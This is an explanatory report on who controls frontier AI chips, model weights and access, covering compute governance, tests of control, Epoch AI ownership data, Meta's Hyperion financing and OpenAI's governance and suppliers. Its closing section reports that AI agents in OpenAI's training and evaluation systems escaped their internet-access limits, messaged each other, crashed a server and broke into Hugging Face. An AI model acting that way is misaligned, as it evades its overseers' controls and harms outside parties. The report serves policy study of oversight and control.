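# Who controls frontier AI compute and model access, and whether rules can bind without identifying them

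## What it means to control AI compute, weights and access

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Developers train and run them on compute, meaning specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them, and the data centres that house them. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers it learns, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Everyone else needs access, usually through an account with a company that runs the model on machines it chooses and answers requests over the internet.

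Chips, weights and access are often in different hands. One company may own the chips, another the building and a third the weights, while a government has authority over all of them. Several governments have written rules for this industry, but people who study those rules disagree about whether a rule can bind anyone before somebody has worked out who really controls the machines. An effective controller is a person or body that can in fact start, direct or stop the use of compute, weights or access, regardless of formal ownership.

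### Why governments regulate compute at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the now-standard argument for governing AI through compute. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but not chips. A big training run is detectable because thousands of chips in one place draw a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a seller or government can keep chips away from someone. It is also quantifiable, since a regulator can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, a handful of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the manufacture of lithography machines, so regulators have few companies to monitor.

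The property of compute that lawmakers have used most is that it can be counted. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from operators of large clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

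Control over compute is less effective than it sounds. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Power readings can reveal a big cluster, but on their own they cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation. A developer can also stay under a threshold by splitting a run across sites, or by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little compute, so, as Sastry and colleagues concede, nobody can reliably find every copy in use. Controlling compute therefore mainly means controlling training and large-scale use.

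### The chain from chip maker to user

A chip maker can refuse new orders, but it loses most of its control over a chip once it sells it. On-chip metering could extend that control by counting a chip's operations and halting it at a licensed limit, but Ansari reports that no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough chips carried it.

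The chip owner, who may never see the chips, can lease them, sell them or take them back when a lease ends. The data-centre operator runs the building, including its power, cooling, network lines and locked doors, and can switch the chips off. The cloud company rents out computing time over the network and can suspend a customer's account or stop a single job. Often one firm does all of this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute provider" for any firm that makes such computing power available, including companies like Meta that mostly supply themselves. If the term left them out, a developer could escape a rule on cloud companies by calling its own use internal.

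Compute providers already collect billing details and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and to measure how much compute the job has used. Unless the customer opens up its code and data, the provider cannot tell what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, but it can still stop the run.

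The AI developer can halt training, withdraw a model from its own service, or cancel a user's access keys. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats such gatekeeping, including the choice to release or withhold the weights, as a governance instrument on a par with written rules. This gatekeeping lasts only as long as the developer keeps the weights to itself.

A user can switch off only its own use of a model. That still matters when the user is a hospital or a bank that has given an AI agent real work to do. In the preprint *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026), of the company Ond Holdings, argues that the model's provider should limit what the model can do, while the organisation that bears the consequences should decide whether a given action goes ahead. A bank that blocks a payment controls that payment, but the model continues to serve the provider's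 other customers.

### Five tests of control

Share of ownership is the easiest test of control to apply, because company registers and filings often record it, but it is weak on its own. A stricter test is who has the legal power to appoint the board or give managers orders they must follow. A third test is who holds a contractual veto, which any party has if the company needs its consent, whether or not it owns shares.

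Operational power depends on control of credentials, encryption keys and the power supply. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) emphasizes this kind of power, and describes control as the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions about it, and act on them. The last kind is a state's power to give orders about people and machines on its territory, and sometimes to its own companies abroad. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a country can overestimate its control if it judges by where data is stored or what its policies declare, because real autonomy depends on who owns the equipment, who supplies it and where it is physically located.

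Banking law has a long-standing answer to the problem of finding control where nobody holds a majority. Under the Federal Reserve's text of the *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956*, a company controls a bank, or another company, if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it owns, controls or can vote 25% or more of any class of voting shares, directly or through others;
- it controls the election of a majority of the directors, in any manner;
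- the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, determines after notice and a chance for a hearing that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

When the Board assesses whether a company has a controlling influence, the Act presumes that a company with less than 5% of the votes does not have control. Shares that trustees hold for a company's benefit normally count as the company's own, so putting shares in a trust does little to conceal control.

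The Board's regulation, *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), sets out when the Board presumes that one company controls another. It presumes control where a company directs another's general management under a contract, whatever its shareholding, which is somewhat at odds with the Act's own 5% line. It also presumes control where a company holds one third of another's total equity, whether or not the shares carry votes. A company with 5% of the votes is presumed to have control if business with it makes up 10% of the other's annual revenues or expenses; that figure falls to 5% for a company with 10% of the votes, and to 2% for one with 15%. A company with 5% of the votes is also presumed to have control if it has a "limiting contractual right", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines as a right that would let it significantly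 restrict the other company's discretion. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The Act is about banks, and it does not make a cloud company the controller of an AI developer. But its sliding scale fits the AI industry fairly well. A majority-ownership test misses a supplier that holds a small stake and a few consent rights but receives a large share of the developer's spending.

In a hypothetical case, a developer rents 20,000 chips for a ninety-day training run. An investment fund owns 55% of the developer's equity, all in non-voting shares. The founder's family company owns 8%, in a special class of shares that elects four of the seven directors. A cloud company owns no part of the developer, but under their contract the developer needs its consent to release the model or move the run to other machines. A separate data-centre operator runs the site for the cloud company, holds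 the administrator credentials and controls the power switches. The site is in a country where neither the developer nor the cloud company is headquartered.

| Test | Who passes it | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ownership | The investment fund | Sell its stake or refuse new money |
| Legal power to direct | The founder's family company | Replace the directors until the board orders a halt |
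| Contractual veto | The cloud company | Block the release, or a move to other machines |
| Operational power | The data-centre operator | Cut the power or lock the accounts, with or without the right to |
| A state's power to order | The government where the site stands | Order the operator to shut down, if it knows of the run |

A regulator who stopped at the ownership figures would write to the fund, the one party in the table that cannot stop anything directly.

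The bank rules would do better. The family company owns an entire class of voting shares and elects a majority of the board, so it meets the Act's test in two ways. If the founder held the shares in her own name, the test would not apply to her, because it covers companies and not individuals. The fund has no votes but more than a third of the equity, so the Board would presume that it has control too. The cloud company would probably not count as having control, unless its consent rights amount to significant influence over the developer's core business decisions. If it held 5% of the votes, its veto alone would raise the presumption of control. The rules would not cover the data-centre operator, because its power is over machines and the rules are about control of companies.

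*Who Can Say No?*, an October 2026 preprint by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, defines control much more strictly. Control requires a person who has the power to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse it, and who stands to lose something by doing nothing. The paper separates technical control, where someone could monitor or halt the system, from institutional control, where identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to do so.

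Nobody in the invented case has control by this definition. The operator can stop the run but doesn't know what the model is learning. The board could find out but relies on someone else to stop the run. No one can recall a copy of the weights once it has left the site. The definition describes well what a well-run laboratory ought to have, but it is less useful for identifying who holds power now. A hidden owner who could halt a run tomorrow and faces no consequences would not meet it, yet would still have effective control. The paper is also new, and three of its authors disclose a relevant interest, since they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

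### What it takes for a rule to bind

A rule binds someone if it places a duty on them, they are within reach, and others can detect a breach and compel compliance. A rule can meet one of these conditions without meeting the rest.

Contracts tend to fail on reach because they bind only those who sign them. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a laboratory facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure itself, or move the work somewhere the contract does not apply. Detection is a separate problem. Sastry and colleagues point out that a court cannot punish a violation it never hears about, and a reporting duty that relies on the developer's own figures can leave violations undetected. Even when a government knows which foreign company broke its rules, it may be unable to make that company comply. Heim and colleagues propose having cloud companies refuse compute to customers who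 lack a required licence or break the rules. They add that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to places with laxer oversight.

The drafters of a rule also have to decide what to attach the duty to. They can attach it to a named person or company, as when a government lists a company and forbids others to deal with it. This is precise, but the company's owners can set up another one under a new name, so the drafters then have to account for ownership as well.

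A rule can assign a duty to a role instead of a named company. Executive Order 14110, for example, required reports from any company that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Officials did not need to identify these companies in advance, but someone still had to notice when one failed to report.

When a rule attaches a duty to an object, the duty stays with the object as it changes hands. US export rules cover chips above set performance levels, regardless of the buyer. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which every advanced chip would carry an identifier and sellers would report each transfer. Rules of this kind are difficult to apply because regulators have to keep track of the object.

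The duty can also attach to a transaction, such as a sale, an export or the opening of a cloud account. This is attractive because a transaction has at least two parties and the seller is usually easy to find. One example is a know-your-customer check, in which the seller establishes who the customer is and who is behind it. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one provider can get around these checks by spreading its work over several others, or over several countries.

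Real rules mix these. An export licence is about a particular chip, a particular shipment and a particular recipient, all at once.

### Must the controllers be found first?

The best reason to think that rules must identify who controls AI is that rules act on people in the end. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that any workable arrangement "ultimately requires identifiable people with defined authority to act". If the power to stop a system belongs to nobody in particular, nobody will use it, and a fine on an empty shell company costs the people behind it very little. On this view, a rule that addresses the wrong party is worse than no rule, because it looks like control. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to name the people who make decisions inside them and whoever can overrule those people from outside. They propose voluntary publication as a first step, with contracts and statutes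 to follow. This falls well short of claiming that no rule can bind until the effective controllers have been identified and constrained.

The opposite view is that the law must come first, because people who gain from obscurity won't identify themselves until they have to. Executive Order 14110 set out to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. To impose that duty, the government needed to identify only the cloud companies. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers at frontier scale. They pointed out that banks already do something similar for their regulators, and that there are far fewer frontier-scale compute providers than banks. However, a check may yield a real name that belongs to a front. Ansari thinks the American experience showed that such reporting is workable, but its accuracy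 against customers who set out to deceive remains untested.

A third group would rather regulate the chokepoints and rely less on identity. Sastry and colleagues compare a harmful AI system to a website that sells illegal drugs. The people behind such a site often stay anonymous, and the best the authorities can do is shut down the servers. A cloud company could likewise cut off an AI system while the search for whoever deployed it continues. This is quick and works even against someone who hides well. But it gives considerable power to whoever orders the shutdown, so Sastry and colleagues want strong procedural safeguards.

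Even with chokepoints, the regulator still has to identify who runs the servers. This is easier than finding a hidden controller only where a separate, more visible firm runs them. A developer with chips on its own premises has no cloud company that could shut down a large run, and no cloud billing records that would reveal one. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether, in each case, the party that is easy to find can also stop the run, and on how long a hidden controller would need to get around that party.

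## Who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. A regulator could cover most of the supply by placing a duty on these five chip owners, but the duty would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent nearly all the compute they use.

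### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch warns that the conversion is approximate, because chips also differ in memory and software, and that it is most accurate for training.

Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. The other four hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia, so they would suffer more than Google if Nvidia refused to sell.

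Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. This figure excludes any cloud capacity they rent abroad and smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI has since estimated the smuggled chips at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The top of that range would more than double the Chinese total.

Nobody has published a full list of the remaining owners. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, probably comes next after the hyperscalers, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch cannot divide roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute among individual owners. These owners include dozens of smaller AI-focused cloud companies (neoclouds) and firms and laboratories that buy their own chips. Some neoclouds own projects that governments outside the US promote as "sovereign AI".

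### Who uses them

In September 2026, Epoch AI published its first full dataset on users of AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers and counts the compute they use for research, training and inference (running finished models). The latest estimates are for December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
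|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, with outside investors |

OpenAI tops this table but owns very few chips. An earlier article, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also put its use at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the AI compute then running worldwide. The range is wide because about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but nobody knows how many were already running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used about 11% of them; if it takes two quarters, about 12 million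 were running and OpenAI used about 14%.

The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute, according to the article. The September estimates add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the higher total but slightly over half of the lower one, so the conclusion depends on how quickly companies install their chips. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

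Even a developer inside a chip-owning company doesn't get all of that company's chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal didn't change who owns Colossus 1, so ownership data wouldn't show that its user had changed.

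Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their clouds, and it is sometimes unclear whether the developer or the cloud company counts as the user of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the chips that serve Anthropic's models this way as used by Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue. It does not count the chips Microsoft ran to serve OpenAI's models as used by OpenAI, because OpenAI did not pay for them and, before 2026, booked only a fifth of the revenue. This choice could change the estimates by 10–25%. In either case, the developer may be unable to move the chips to its own research, so the cloud company has operational control of them, whoever books the revenue.

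### How Epoch makes its estimates

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have, so Epoch estimates the numbers from financial and electricity data. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia sold by dividing Nvidia's revenue from them by typical prices. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one pays. Epoch splits that revenue using analysts' estimates, which for 2024 put Microsoft at about 21% of the data-centre total, Meta at 11%, and Amazon and Google at 8% each.

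Epoch then compared the result with capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

Discounts require a smaller correction. If large customers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

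Epoch attributes the chips that Google and Amazon design to those companies. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of xAI's data centres, and Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips largely from sales of the versions Nvidia made for China.

Epoch estimates OpenAI's compute from its disclosed capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100, together with its share of the servers and network equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer chips do two and a half times the work of an H100 for about 2,100 watts each. Assuming that OpenAI rented old and new chips in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, Epoch estimates that it had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A largely separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million, which is a good reason to trust the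 figure.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the difference. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch has to estimate how the parent companies divide their chips internally. Epoch AI (2026) says its models involve "some guesswork", and the order of the top two developers in the table could easily be wrong. It is much more certain that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute.

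The ownership data have a different weakness, which matters more for questions of control. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria and advises against using its figures to determine a company's assets. For example, xAI and outside investors jointly own Colossus 2, but Epoch lists all of it under xAI. Companies can also pledge chips as collateral, which gives lenders a claim that the dataset does not record. The dataset also omits landlords. Oracle leases its data centres, so many of its chips are in buildings that others own.

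Epoch's ownership data also omit the country where the chips are. Knowing the country would not show who uses them, because customers can access many large systems remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out.

### Who controls Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta is building a campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it had put the project into a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out about $3 billion.

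The venture will own the campus. Its budget of about $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections, but the announcement does not list chips. Meta will presumably buy or rent those separately, in which case the chips and the buildings will have different owners. *Study*, a post by findvalue23 on a personal investment blog, names Laidley, a company further down the ownership chain, as the eventual owner of the campus. If the post is right, neither Meta's name nor Blue Owl's would appear on the property title.

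The money came mostly from bonds. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, Beignet Investor LLC issued $27.3 billion of debt to finance "its partnership with Meta". Beignet is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to carry out one transaction. Fortune (2025) reported that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds.

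Published accounts differ on who owns Beignet. Fortune describes it as the joint venture, and IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) says Meta and Blue Owl own it jointly. S&P's wording suggests that Beignet is Meta's partner in the venture, and Meta's announcement also describes the debt as part of the capital Blue Owl raised. S&P is probably right, since it analysed the deal to rate it. A reader of the financial press could therefore misidentify the borrower, even though this is one of the most closely watched data-centre financings in the world.

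Meta has guaranteed the value of the campus but, under the terms it announced, not the bonds themselves. Its leases begin in 2029 and run for an initial four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operations and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, Meta must pay the venture the difference, up to a cap. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. The Information reported that S&P's analysts considered the deal itself quite risky, and that Meta's backing helped lift the rating to one notch below Meta's own.

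Accountants and rating agencies have found it hard to say whether Meta controls the venture. Under US accounting rules, the answer depends partly on who directs the activities that matter most to the venture's finances. Meta says these are decisions about finding new tenants or buyers for the campus, and that it does not make them, so it leaves the venture's debt off its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, approved this but called the assessment "especially challenging", according to IFR. S&P also accepted the treatment, but said a site so important to Meta would normally belong on Meta's books. Moody's called the disclosures around such deals "opaque". It calculated that the five hyperscalers had $969 billion in lease commitments at the end of 2025, more than two thirds of which were not yet on their balance sheets.

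The accountants are asking who would decide what happens to the campus if Meta left. A regulator who wants to know who can stop a training run should not rely on their answer. As long as Meta stays, it leases every building, manages the property, and will almost certainly hold the credentials for the machines, so it could stop them at once.

Everyone else's power is slower or less direct. Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture, but a landlord cannot ordinarily shut down a tenant who pays the rent, and Meta has the option to renew. The bondholders might gain some control of the campus after a default, but how much depends on the terms of the bonds, which Beignet sold privately. Entergy, the local utility, could cut off the electricity, though its executives call the 15-year supply agreement irrevocable. It also has reason not to, because Meta is paying for seven new gas plants, according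 to HotHardware's *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject* (2026).

Advocacy groups asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission, which oversees utilities, to check that household customers were still protected from the data center project's costs after its ownership changed. According to Business Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn’t warrant investigation*, the commission declined after its staff found no reason to act. Executives at Entergy, the utility, pointed to payments that fall due as the work proceeds and to a guarantee from the parent company, presumably Meta. If they are right, Entergy can recover its costs whoever owns the buildings. The commission could therefore leave the ownership structure alone, but only because it was asking who would pay for the electricity.

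Hyperion may also gain more owners. In July 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* that Meta had expanded the project to 5 gigawatts. The 2025 bonds were for a campus of about 2 gigawatts, and the same venture might not own the rest.

### What a regulator could learn about one cluster

For a large American site like Hyperion, a regulator could use public sources to identify the company behind the project, the main investors, the tenant, the utility and the approximate power supply in an afternoon. That is enough to know whom to question first. Public sources would not show who holds the administrator credentials, what the leases allow each side to do, or who would take over after a default, so the regulator would need the power to demand documents. Meta, as a listed American company, would find such a demand hard to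 ignore.

The user of a rented cluster is harder to identify. Amazon owns a campus in Indiana with about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. Epoch treats Anthropic as the only or main user because many press reports say Amazon built the campus for Anthropic. Epoch is less certain about a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, but considers the same conclusion likely and cites at least one industry analyst. These inferences about which company rents the chips are reasonable, but they would not help a regulator find out what was running on the chips on a given day or whether Amazon had let another customer use them.

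Public data on AI chips are best for companies that report to investors. CoreWeave is listed and does little besides rent out AI compute, and Epoch can estimate its chips to within a few per cent. Google DeepMind's parent is also listed but does not publish how it divides its chips, and the top of Epoch's range for DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom. A small private cloud company may not appear in the data by name, so a regulator may not know whom to contact about its cluster. Epoch thinks that most smuggled chips pass through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, and at least one cloud company there, Megaspeed, has faced an allegation that chips it ordered went to China.

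## OpenAI: who can direct the company, its models and its computers

A foundation owns less than a quarter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but appoints all of the company's directors. Other companies own nearly all of the computers OpenAI uses. Its internal structure is unusually well documented because the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed it in 2025 and got OpenAI's promises in writing. Most of its supplier contracts, however, are secret. OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026, and there is no public sign that anyone outside the company ordered it to.

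### The foundation and the board

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business from a limited liability company under a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds ordinary equity in the corporation and a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it power over the board.

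According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board alone appoints the corporation's directors, and can remove them, as long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares. The memorandum describes only the power to appoint as "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director, but the foundation would still choose the replacement. The corporation needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares.

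A regulator who looked only at ownership would underestimate the foundation's control of OpenAI. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, put the foundation's equity at close to $200 billion, about 23% of the company's $852 billion valuation in its then-latest funding round. But the foundation elects a majority of the board, which alone would count as control under the US banking test.

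The foundation and the corporation have almost the same directors. In September 2026 every member of the foundation's board except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. To replace the corporation's directors, most of the foundation's board members would have to vote to remove themselves. The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sits only on the foundation's board. By September it had not named one, and the two directors it had added that summer joined both boards. Both new directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

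The legal power to direct OpenAI was not enough to control it in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Nobody disputed that the board had the authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without the staff.

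### The safety committee's veto

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, has the clearest veto over OpenAI's models. It can require the corporation to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter may attend all the corporation's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission (to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity) and not shareholders' profits.

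The committee has used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. By that standard, OpenAI's committee does better than one whose power has never been used or tested. But the evidence comes from Kolter, who chairs the committee, and OpenAI has not published the reasons for the delays.

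It's less clear whether the committee can stop training. The memorandum gives it oversight of both development and deployment, but explicitly mentions halting only releases. The memorandum also required a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions. That right might cover a training run, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count.

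The committee also has to learn of a problem in time to act. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The second description is strange for a body that can veto releases, although he was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employs safety researchers.

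### What the attorneys general can enforce

California has authority over OpenAI because the company has its headquarters and charitable assets there, and Delaware has authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) set conditions for not objecting to the restructuring, including that the foundation alone has the power to appoint directors. California's memorandum covers many of the same issues, and OpenAI agreed that a state court in San Francisco would settle any dispute about it. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

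The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The state's attorney general could use that time to go to court, though the notice requirement doesn't give him a veto. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense, and senior people from the corporation must be available to meet his office every quarter.

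The two states knew whom to bind, and they placed duties on a named nonprofit with a known board, both within a court's jurisdiction. Detecting a breach is harder. If the directors let a risky training run continue because a delay would cost too much, they would breach the rule against weighing profits in a safety decision. But the attorney general could prove it only with documents or testimony from inside OpenAI, and by the time he had them the run would probably be over. The memorandum does not let him order a run to stop. It also rests on OpenAI's own account of itself, which the attorney general relied on when he agreed not to object.

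The federal government could also become a shareholder. In June 2026 OpenAI was in talks with the Trump administration about a government stake, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Neither side has published terms, so it is unclear whether the shares would carry votes. The government has also asked developers to stage their releases, which is a different kind of power from share ownership and more like the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

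### Shareholders and Microsoft's licence

Microsoft said it held roughly 27% of OpenAI when the restructuring closed. Its stake is probably about 23% now, unless it bought more, because OpenAI has since sold many new shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about a seventh of the company at the price investors paid. Amazon had committed $50 billion of that, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If they pay in full, Amazon gets about 6% of the company, and Nvidia and SoftBank about 3.5% each. A further round in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, added investors including a group from the United Arab Emirates. The shares sold in that round will amount to less than 2% of the company even if it reaches its $20 billion ceiling.

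The exact figures are in a draft registration statement that OpenAI filed confidentially with the US securities regulator. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* explains that OpenAI must publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting a share offering to investors. Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027.

None of these investors can appoint a director, but they can refuse to put in more money, and OpenAI needs a lot of it. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Withholding money could force OpenAI to cut back within months or years, but it couldn't halt a particular training run next week.

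Until April 2026, Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. Under their amended agreement, OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud company (Microsoft, 2026). The products still appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft both cannot and chooses not to support what they need. This might delay a launch on another cloud, but it doesn't let Microsoft forbid one.

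Microsoft's exclusivity was already weakening in February 2026, when OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Two months later, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales. Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC source, reports that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

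Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It resells the models from its own cloud, on machines it runs, so it might be able to keep serving them to customers if OpenAI shut down its own service. The published terms do not show whether Microsoft must withdraw a model that OpenAI's safety committee has halted. This is probably the most important gap in what outsiders know about OpenAI's contracts, because without such a requirement a halted model could stay in use through Microsoft.

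### The companies that run the computers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon among the companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon may become one of OpenAI's largest suppliers, since OpenAI plans to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, slightly more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

A supplier that runs its own machines could stop an OpenAI job on them within minutes, even if the contract didn't allow it. OpenAI would then have to find tens of thousands of available chips elsewhere and, if they were of a different kind, adapt its software to them. But no single supplier could stop all of OpenAI's work, and each can do less damage as OpenAI adds more suppliers. The April agreement removed the main obstacle to using them all.

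Suppliers also have little reason to cut OpenAI off. They would lose the rent, and Amazon and Microsoft would damage their own investments. There is no public evidence that any supplier has cut off OpenAI over safety, or threatened to. OpenAI has not published its supply contracts, so outsiders can't tell which breaches would entitle a supplier to suspend service, or how much warning it would have to give. A supplier could almost certainly suspend service over an unpaid bill, but it might not be entitled to do so over a dangerous training run.

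In January 2025 SoftBank announced Stargate, a programme to build data centres in the United States, with OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The full agreements are not public, but SoftBank could presumably decline to pay for the next site. That would not give it the credentials for machines already running. Nvidia, now also an OpenAI shareholder, could likewise refuse new orders, but this would not affect the chips already in use.

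### Who stopped work in 2026

In May 2026 AI agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems began getting around limits on their internet access and passing each other messages. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. According to Not For Private Gain's account of OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June the people handling the problem traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.

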